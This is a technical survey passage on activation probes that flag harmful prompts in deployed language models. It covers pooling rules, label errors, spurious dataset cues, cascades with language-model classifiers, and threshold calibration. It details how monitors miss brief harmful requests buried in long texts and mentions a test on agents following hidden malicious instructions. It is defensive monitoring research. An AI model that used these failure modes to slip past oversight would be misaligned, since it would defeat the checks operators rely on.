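Suppose every harmful text has 20 tokens, with a passage feature active on all of them and a keyword feature active on only one. Both features have a strength of 1 when active, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Harmless texts have neither feature. Averaging over a harmful text's tokens leaves the passage feature at 1 but reduces the keyword feature to 0.05. Early in training, a mean-pooled probe weights the features in that ratio, so the keyword token scores 1.05 and the other nineteen score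 1. A max-pooled probe instead learns both features equally if the keyword token has the highest score, so that token scores 2 and the others score 1. Both probes are trained on the same activations and labels, so the difference between nearly flat scores and a clear peak comes from the pooling.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that max pooling can make training unstable and generalise poorly, because a single item gets all the credit for the label.

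### Evidence from sound recordings

Sound-detection researchers face the same mismatch and can measure its effects, because some of their test data give the exact start and end times of each sound. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained networks to detect 17 vehicle and warning sounds in ten-second clips, using labels that only listed which sounds each clip contained. The table shows the number of detections the networks made in one-second segments of the test clips.

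| Pooling during training | Correct detections | False detections | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1,206 | 1,253 | 3,154 |
| Mean | 2,114 | 3,758 | 2,246 |
| Softmax | 2,121 | 3,437 | 2,239 |
| Attention | 1,926 | 3,309 | 2,434 |
| Linear softmax | 1,832 | 2,187 | 2,528 |

The mean-pooled network fired on 2.4 times as many segments as the max-pooled one, and nearly two thirds of its detections were false. But it scored slightly higher on whole clips (F1 of 0.50 against 0.45). A test on whole texts could similarly miss a large difference in token scores.

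Softmax pooling behaved much like the mean for Wang and colleagues because they applied it to probabilities. A segment with a probability of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of one with a probability of 0. Probe scores have no upper limit, so a score of 6 gets about 400 times the weight of a score of 0, and softmax pooling behaves more like the maximum.

Linear softmax, which uses each probability as its own weight, had the best balance of errors. In a positive clip, it raises a segment's probability if that probability is more than half the clip's pooled probability and lowers it if it is less.

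Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the scores. On a negative clip, training can lower the pooled score by shifting weight to low-scoring segments instead of lowering the scores of false detections. In one clip without a bus, the attention network correctly predicted no bus for the whole clip but gave high probabilities to several moments. Colouring a text by an attention probe's raw token values, without the weights, could mislead in the same way.

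These were whole networks trained on sound, so the factor of 2.4 may not carry over to linear probes. But the same equations describe the push on each item in a linear probe, so the density of probe scores depends partly on the training objective.

### Probes that react to single words

Some training objectives produce the opposite fault, in which a few words decide the result. Cunningham and colleagues designed theirs for a monitor that has to score a response while the model is still writing it. It has two parts. The first, called SWiM for "sliding window mean", replaces each token's score with z̄ₜ, the average over the latest 16 tokens. The second computes a loss for every window and weights the windows by their scores:

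loss = Σ qₜ ℓ(y, z̄ₜ)

Here ℓ is the logistic-regression loss, and qₜ is e^(z̄ₜ) divided by its sum over all windows. (McKenzie and colleagues' softmax weights apply to the scores instead of the losses.)

Suppose a harmful conversation has 2,900 windows in a harmless opening, each with a score of −4, and 100 harmful windows, each with a score of 2. Equal weighting would give the opening 97% of the weight, but this objective gives it about 7%. The opening can therefore keep its low scores while adding little to the loss. In a harmless conversation, any window with a high score gets most of the weight, so false alarms raise the loss sharply. Cunningham and colleagues found that smoothing and weighting each made jailbreaks less successful, and that the two worked best together.

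He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes trained this way still raise false alarms on technical terms. In one example, the SWiM probe flagged a novelist's request for believable names for fictional diseases, which mentioned "Neo-Ebola".

Their alternative makes two changes. Top-K pooling averages the K highest window scores, with K set to 8, and compares that average with the label. A variance penalty then discourages uneven scores in harmless conversations:

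penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The weight pₜ is 1/(1 + e^(−z̄ₜ/2)), so high-scoring windows count for more, and μ is the average window score weighted by pₜ. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations too made detection slightly worse, perhaps because the harmful parts of a conversation can be far apart.

The main measure was a log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lowest rates. The table shows the results on biology conversations, in percent.

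| Training objective | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Top-K | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top-K with variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the improvement came from top-K pooling. He and colleagues also report that the full method detected 35.55% more harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the 16.80% reported alongside it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. The ordinary AUROC for Llama rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, so it barely reflected the improvement.

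He and colleagues explain the gain by saying that several windows must now support a detection, but under the formula those windows can all get their high scores from the same token. There is one window for each token position, so a single token belongs to 16 consecutive windows. If a token scores 80 and its neighbours score −2, each of those windows averages 3.1, and the top eight can all contain that token. The variance penalty does discourage such a peak in harmless text. Detection clearly improves, but it is less clear why.

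The new objective also reduced the variance of the window scores in both harmful and harmless conversations. This is direct evidence, from a language model, that the training objective changes how graded a probe's scores are.

Misleading vocabulary was still a problem for the method. He and colleagues wrote 448 clearly innocent prompts containing 64 alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the main tests, and the new method beat SWiM by only 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, it did not consistently beat simpler pooling.

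In all three models, mean pooling was the worst method for separating chemical-weapons requests from harmless chemistry conversations. This fits the prediction that mean pooling favours lasting features such as topic. But it was also among the weakest methods on random harmless conversations, so topic may not fully explain the result.

### Directions learned at the last token

Training only on last tokens puts no constraint on the scores of the tokens before them. In an appendix to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker measured what happens when someone uses such a direction on every token. They compared three ways of scoring a text:

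- The first method fits the direction on last tokens and scores only the last token.
- The second uses the same direction but scores every token and keeps the maximum.
- The third fits a new direction on each text's average activation and scores that average.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum over tokens | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
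| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

Scoring every token and keeping the maximum lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. Sadeghi and Becker left out special tokens, so a massive activation on the start-of-text marker cannot explain the drop, although punctuation might contribute. Taking the maximum also picks up the largest random error in a text, which would lower the AUROC even for a direction that worked equally well at every position.

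For sentiment, which runs through a whole review, averaging activations across tokens worked about as well as using the last token. Fitting the direction on average activations and taking the maximum token score never beat the last-token method. None of the variants fitted a direction to the individual tokens at all positions, so the appendix doesn't show how well that would work.

### Cues that come with the dataset

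A probe can also learn a difference between two datasets that has nothing to do with the concept. To build their data for detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Some Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. The sets also differed in formatting, such as how often prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before training the probes described earlier.

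If they had not, a probe could have learned that instructions are harmful and questions are harmless. It would then have scored recipes and user manuals higher than other ordinary text, probably over whole passages, because giving instructions is a context feature. In the 20-token example, the passage feature could just as well be "this text gives instructions" or "a language model wrote this text", and mean pooling would still give it twenty times the weight of the keyword. A cue present throughout the positive texts therefore produces scores that are dense in every sense wherever that cue appears.

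A local cue can instead make a probe's scores peak at particular tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts often ended in a space. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. They then ran a logistic-regression probe, trained on the last tokens of the same texts, over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The start-of-text marker had the highest average score, at 6.9, and most of the other top tokens were punctuation. This probe would give a sharp peak at the end of nearly every sentence, whether a human or ChatGPT wrote it.

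The test on the Pile comes closer than any heatmap to measuring how a probe behaves on ordinary text. But Kantamneni and colleagues list only the tokens with the highest average scores, so the overall distribution of scores is still unknown. The start-of-text marker may also score highest because of its massive activation.

Text length can also be a cue. In three tasks on news topics, the same latent separated the classes with an AUROC of about 0.99. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was detecting text length.

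### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels push scores towards the middle. Suppose annotators mislabel a random share ε of the examples in each of two equally large classes. Even for a flawless example, the best estimate of the probability that its label is positive is then 1 − ε or ε, so the scores settle at about

± log((1 − ε)/ε)

With 1% of labels wrong, a calibrated probe gives obvious examples log-odds of about ±4.6. With 25% wrong, it gives them only about ±1.1, so obvious examples get middling scores. Because the order of the scores doesn't change, the AUROC on correctly labelled data could stay high.

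A rate of 25% is plausible. Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets included CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

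Real labelling errors are seldom random. On held-out sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was right more often than a probe on 128 latents, which was right more often than ordinary logistic regression, although all three were about equally accurate overall. This suggests that the errors follow a pattern that the more flexible probes partly learned. Random errors mostly shrink the scores, but errors with a pattern can also turn the probe towards the wrong direction.

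### Testing for artifacts

The most direct test uses matched negatives, which resemble the positives in everything except the concept. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) made pairs of multi-step arithmetic conversations that differed only in whether an earlier answer was right or silently wrong. Probes on five model variants detected the wrong answer with an AUROC above 0.98. A probe on the last token's embedding scored exactly 0.5, as it should when both conversations end in the same token.

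Even these pairs are not perfectly matched, because a wrong answer can have an unusual size or unit. Goel and colleagues therefore trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model, and holding out all versions of each problem changed it by at most 0.003. However, the same probes could not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). A probe trained on a clean dataset can therefore be reliable but detect a slightly different property from the one a monitor is meant to detect.

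Goel and colleagues generated all their problems with the same templates, so they did not test their probe on data from another source. Data from one source may share quirks that a probe can rely on. Smith and colleagues tested their probe on unfamiliar data from other sources, and its near-perfect result is good evidence that it did not depend on leftover formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca.

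Control labels test how well a probe can fit meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed them in 2019, giving each word an arbitrary label and comparing the probe's accuracy on those labels with its accuracy on the real ones. The comparison is needed because a linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can usually fit any labels on 4,000 texts. Probes trained on arbitrary labels could serve as another baseline for the spread of token scores on ordinary text, alongside the random directions suggested earlier.

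Control labels would not reveal the question-mark problem, because they are arbitrary, and question marks correlate only with the real labels. A better control is a probe trained to distinguish two sources using only harmless text from each. If its direction is similar to the harm probe's, the harm probe has probably learned something about the sources.

Reading the highest-scoring passages in ordinary text takes little effort and no labels, and it revealed the punctuation cue immediately. Sampling some middling scores is also useful, because a cue that runs through whole passages may slightly raise the scores of thousands of tokens without putting any of them among the highest.

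### New data or a new objective

Researchers can remove an accidental cue by adding new data. In the cyberattack example they would add harmless security text, and for the question-mark cue they would add harmless instructions and harmful questions. Changing the pooling rule would not help, because the cue lowers the loss under every rule. Relabelling can correct the CoLA errors, but no pooling rule can recover information that the labels contradict.

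When scores sit near zero because every token has the label of its text, more data of the same kind will not fix them. Doubling the number of harmless texts lowers the log-odds of every token by 0.69, which is the same as changing the constant b. To give harmless openings clearly lower scores than harmful passages, researchers need either labels for individual tokens or an objective, such as softmax weighting, that does not penalize low scores early in a harmful text. Likewise, researchers who want to read a probe at every position have to train it at every position, however many last-token examples they have.

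False alarms on technical terms are harder to assign to one cause. Cunningham and colleagues' training set already contained plenty of harmless scientific text, so He and colleagues blame the objective. But they did not vary the amount of that text while keeping the objective fixed, and the data may matter too. In their own chemistry experiment, they generated the training requests in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, from the same combination of rule, persona and situation. The new objective then improved on SWiM by only 2 to 3 points of log-space AUROC, compared with 14 to 20 points in biology. The two experiments also used different test sets, so the pairing may not be the only reason for the smaller improvement.

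Pooling and smoothing are unlikely to fix some false positives. Most of the probes, including the new one, flagged players who wanted advice on a video game about spreading a disease. A long conversation about such a game has many windows about infection and transmission, and their scores are consistently high. A probe can separate it from a real request only if the activations also represent that the subject is a game and the training data include enough such conversations for the probe to learn to use that information.

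## From token scores to alarms

The rule a monitor uses to pool thousands of token scores into one verdict determines how small errors on single tokens add up. A rule that works on a short prompt can fail completely on a long one.

### Text length, the maximum and the mean

Under the maximum, one high score is enough to flag a text. If each harmless token has a chance p of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a text of n tokens is

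1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens, 63% for 100,000 and over 99.99% for a million. To keep that chance at 1% for a million tokens, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

Real token scores are correlated, which usually lowers these figures. Without the independence assumption, the false alarm rate for a text can be anywhere from p to the smaller of np and 1 (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Suppose high scores come in runs of 20 tokens because a context feature stays active. The same number of high scores then produces a twentieth as many separate alarms, and the rate for a million-token text falls to about 39%.

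Correlation across a whole conversation matters even more. If all the false detections occur in the 2% of conversations that are about network security, at most 2% of harmless conversations can set off the monitor, however long the conversations are. These false alarms then affect people like the network administrator in the earlier cyberattack example.

The mean has the opposite fault. Suppose a text has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, and someone adds a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score +5. The mean rises only from −1 to −0.9993. In a text with only 900 ordinary tokens, the same request would raise it to −0.4. A threshold between −1 and −0.9993 would not work in practice, because differences in topic and formatting change the mean by far more than 0.0007.

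### Windows, running averages and attention

Several pooling rules average over a short stretch of text and keep the highest result. A rolling window of w tokens gives

S = max over t of (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ)/w

An exponential average instead updates one running number, mₜ, which starts at zero:

mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, with S = max over t of mₜ

Kramár and colleagues set the exponential average's α to 0.5, so the latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe with a 16-token window but use an exponential average when the monitor runs, because it needs very little memory.

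Attention pooling learns how much each token should count:

S = Σ e^(qₜ)vₜ / Σ e^(qₜ)

Here vₜ is the token's score and qₜ is a second learned number that sets its weight. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add their results. The monitor can update both sums as each token arrives, so it does not have to go back over earlier tokens. Rolling attention applies the same formula within a short window and keeps the highest value.

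The table compares these rules on the invented request above and on a harmless text with one stray token that scores +8. The windows have ten tokens. For attention, q is 6 on the request and on the stray token, and 0 elsewhere.

| Pooling rule | Request among 900 tokens | Request among 900,000 tokens | One stray token among 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
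| Exponential average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rolling window | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Attention | 4.9 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Rolling attention | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Attention works well on the short text, where the request gets 98% of the weight. On the long text, each request token still gets about 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, but there are so many ordinary tokens that the request's share falls to 4%.

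The rolling window is the only rule here that detects the request in both texts and ignores the stray token. Rolling attention would also ignore the stray token if the trained probe gave it no extra weight. However, a plain rolling window would dilute the scores of a harmful passage much shorter than ten tokens.

### Short training prompts and million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on probes for cyber misuse in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples. Nearly all were short prompts, because activations for million-token texts do not fit in their training hardware's memory.

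The harmless long test texts were coding requests combined with whole code repositories, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A second set placed harmful requests in similarly long code. Other sets covered short attacks, ordinary short prompts, multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

The team chose each threshold on validation data that contained no long texts. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5 and false alarms on the harmless security questions by 2. The last column of the table applies the same weights to all the test sets.

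| Method | Harmless long texts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-attention probe (selected) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
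| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe found most short attacks and almost no long ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The exponential average found nearly all the long attacks but flagged 110 of the 812 harmless long texts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean, so related subject matter, as well as length, must have raised some of its scores.

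In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe flagged none of the harmless long texts and missed most of the attacks. This looks like dilution, although they describe such probes as firing too readily on long texts.

The attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so comparing them with the linear probes does not isolate the effect of pooling. Comparing plain with rolling attention comes closer to isolating it, and rolling attention reduced the share of missed long attacks from 87.88% to 3.03%. In another test, a probe was trained with attention but used each head's maximum to pool its scores. It missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long texts.

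Training on long texts worked about as well as rolling attention but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The ranking of the best methods is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

They also repeated the comparison with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5. The selected probe flagged only 0.37% of harmless long texts but missed 9.96% of long attacks, while the mean-pooled probe missed every long attack.

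### When the evidence runs through the whole text

The mean did much better in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, where no text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations on examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean gave the best results, while the last token was consistently poor.

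They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and these three rules use all of them. The maximum and the rolling window performed almost as well on a medical dataset, perhaps because particular words indicate the stakes there.

The best pooling rule therefore depends on the concept and the length of the text. Averaging works well for a property that runs through a short conversation, but a brief request inside a long document is better suited to a window. A company that needs to detect both could run two rules on the same token scores, but it would have to set their thresholds together, because each rule adds false alarms.

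Even with good pooling, these probes were not accurate enough to use alone. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% or more can be acceptable.

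### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap probe reads everything and a language model reads only what the probe selects. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the monitor treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the monitor treats it as harmful.
- If the score is between the two, the language model decides.

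Graded scores let the monitor flag borderline inputs for a second look. A probe that output only yes or no could give the same "no" to a cake recipe and a borderline question about network scanning, leaving the monitor no way to flag only the question. Graded scores also let a company widen or narrow the middle band to fit its budget.

A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower test error, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix.

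A cascade can outperform its language model if the probe makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. They therefore keep the probe's score after escalation and combine the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The selection rule should reflect how rare the harmful cases are. McKenzie and colleagues send the texts with probe scores nearest the median to the language model, then average the probe's and the model's scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, sending 40% of the texts this way worked as well as having the model read all of them.

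But half of their test examples were high-stakes, so the median score was near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and the borderline cases score near the top. Cunningham and colleagues instead escalate everything above a threshold, which makes more sense for rare harms.

### A month of Claude traffic

Anthropic ran this cascade on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the cascade scored real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

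If the probe's threshold had triggered refusals directly, it would have blocked about one query in 18. Because it was only a first stage, it mostly just added some computation. The whole system used about one fortieth of the compute of a classifier that runs on every exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the original system in 2025. The improvement is less clear in their own comparison of systems, which gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a cascade of two language models without a probe. The probe's main advantage over that cascade was that it cut compute by a factor of about eight.

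Some of the queries in the 0.05% may have been harmful, so the figure is also not a false positive rate. It doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system let through, either. The evidence on those comes from people paid to try to defeat the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

### Setting a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If a second-stage model then confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 100 false alarms remain. Most alarms will be correct only if the false positive rate of the whole system is below about 1 in 10,000.

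A company can start from the number of false alarms it can afford and find the threshold from harmless conversations. The simplest method sets the threshold at the highest score among m of them. If the conversations are independent and resemble future traffic, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most

(1 − α)ᵐ

Gao calculates that 59 harmless conversations are enough to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 conversations and a limit of 0.05% requires 5,990. Thousands of tokens from one conversation count as a single example because their scores are correlated.

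This guarantee covers only false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in data it had read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Other monitors in the same test had false alarm rates of 18.7–20% at thresholds set for 10%.

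These rates show how badly a threshold can transfer, but the test was small and used one 7-billion-parameter model. Each case also pooled ten attempts at the same task, so the rates do not apply to an agent that tries once.

Larger tests followed in late 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token. It flags a session as soon as any token's score crosses a threshold, which is set separately for user requests and model output.

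They set these thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the whole sessions in a difficult harmless set. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. With a limit of 1%, it caught 65.0%. The table shows how often the 5% setting gave false alarms on different kinds of harmless data.

| Harmless data | Share flagged |
|---|---|
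| Coding sessions with real users | 0.56% |
| Synthetic agent sessions | 2.48% |
| Single questions about security | 5.73% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Sessions from Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.30% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but even without that figure, the rate varies by a factor of twelve at the same setting. A company therefore needs to calibrate on its own traffic and check the main kinds of conversation separately. It should also check by length, because an average over mostly short conversations can be low even when the rate on long ones is high.

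The probe flagged few of the coding sessions, though the longest ran to 1.02 million tokens. If token scores were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.56% on sessions of 100,000 tokens would require a false alarm rate per token of about 1 in 18 million. The result is less surprising because token scores are correlated and the thresholds were set on whole sessions.

Real traffic usually comes without labels. If harmful conversations are much rarer than the false alarms a company will accept, the company can treat all the traffic as harmless when it sets the threshold. This stops working when the limit on false alarms is very strict. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the company allows alarms on only one in 10,000, the highest scores may belong mostly to harmful conversations, and the threshold could end up above many of them. People then need to read the top-scoring conversations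 and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

More companies were working on such monitors by late 2026. Alfano and colleagues cite production cyber monitors that Goodfire built for the open model Kimi K3, and activation classifiers from OpenAI. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes while a model serves users and can stop a request before the next token. The library's users can choose whether a request continues or stops if the probe takes too long.

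### What a highlighted token can show

Monitoring tools often highlight the tokens where a probe's score crosses the threshold. The score at a token depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so a highlighted word may be harmless. Smoothing can also spread one very high score over the tokens that follow it.

Alfano and colleagues compared the timing of their probe's first alarm with the first harmful chunk in 2,828 harmful sessions. The alarm came within that chunk in 1,586 sessions, later in 795 and earlier in 279, and the probe never fired in the other 168. A reviewer who read only the highlighted passage would therefore often miss where the harm began.

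Some of the early alarms are correct. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful after all. Earlier text in the session could have raised the probe's scores on others.

Training probes with a label for each chunk made the highlights more accurate. The researchers trained pairs of matching probes, one with chunk labels and the other with a single label per session, and scored them using AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%. In one pair, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for the probe with session labels. But the probe with session labels was slightly better at recognising harmful sessions (0.958 against 0.947).

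With attention pooling, a word with a high score may hardly affect the probe's classification of the prompt. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" had the highest token score, but the probe gave most of its weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

Removing a word and running the prompt again is a better test of whether the word mattered. McKenzie and colleagues did this with a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency", which showed that this word was behind the false alarm. The test would have given the same result if the emergency had been real, so a reviewer still has to read the conversation to decide whether an alarm is correct.
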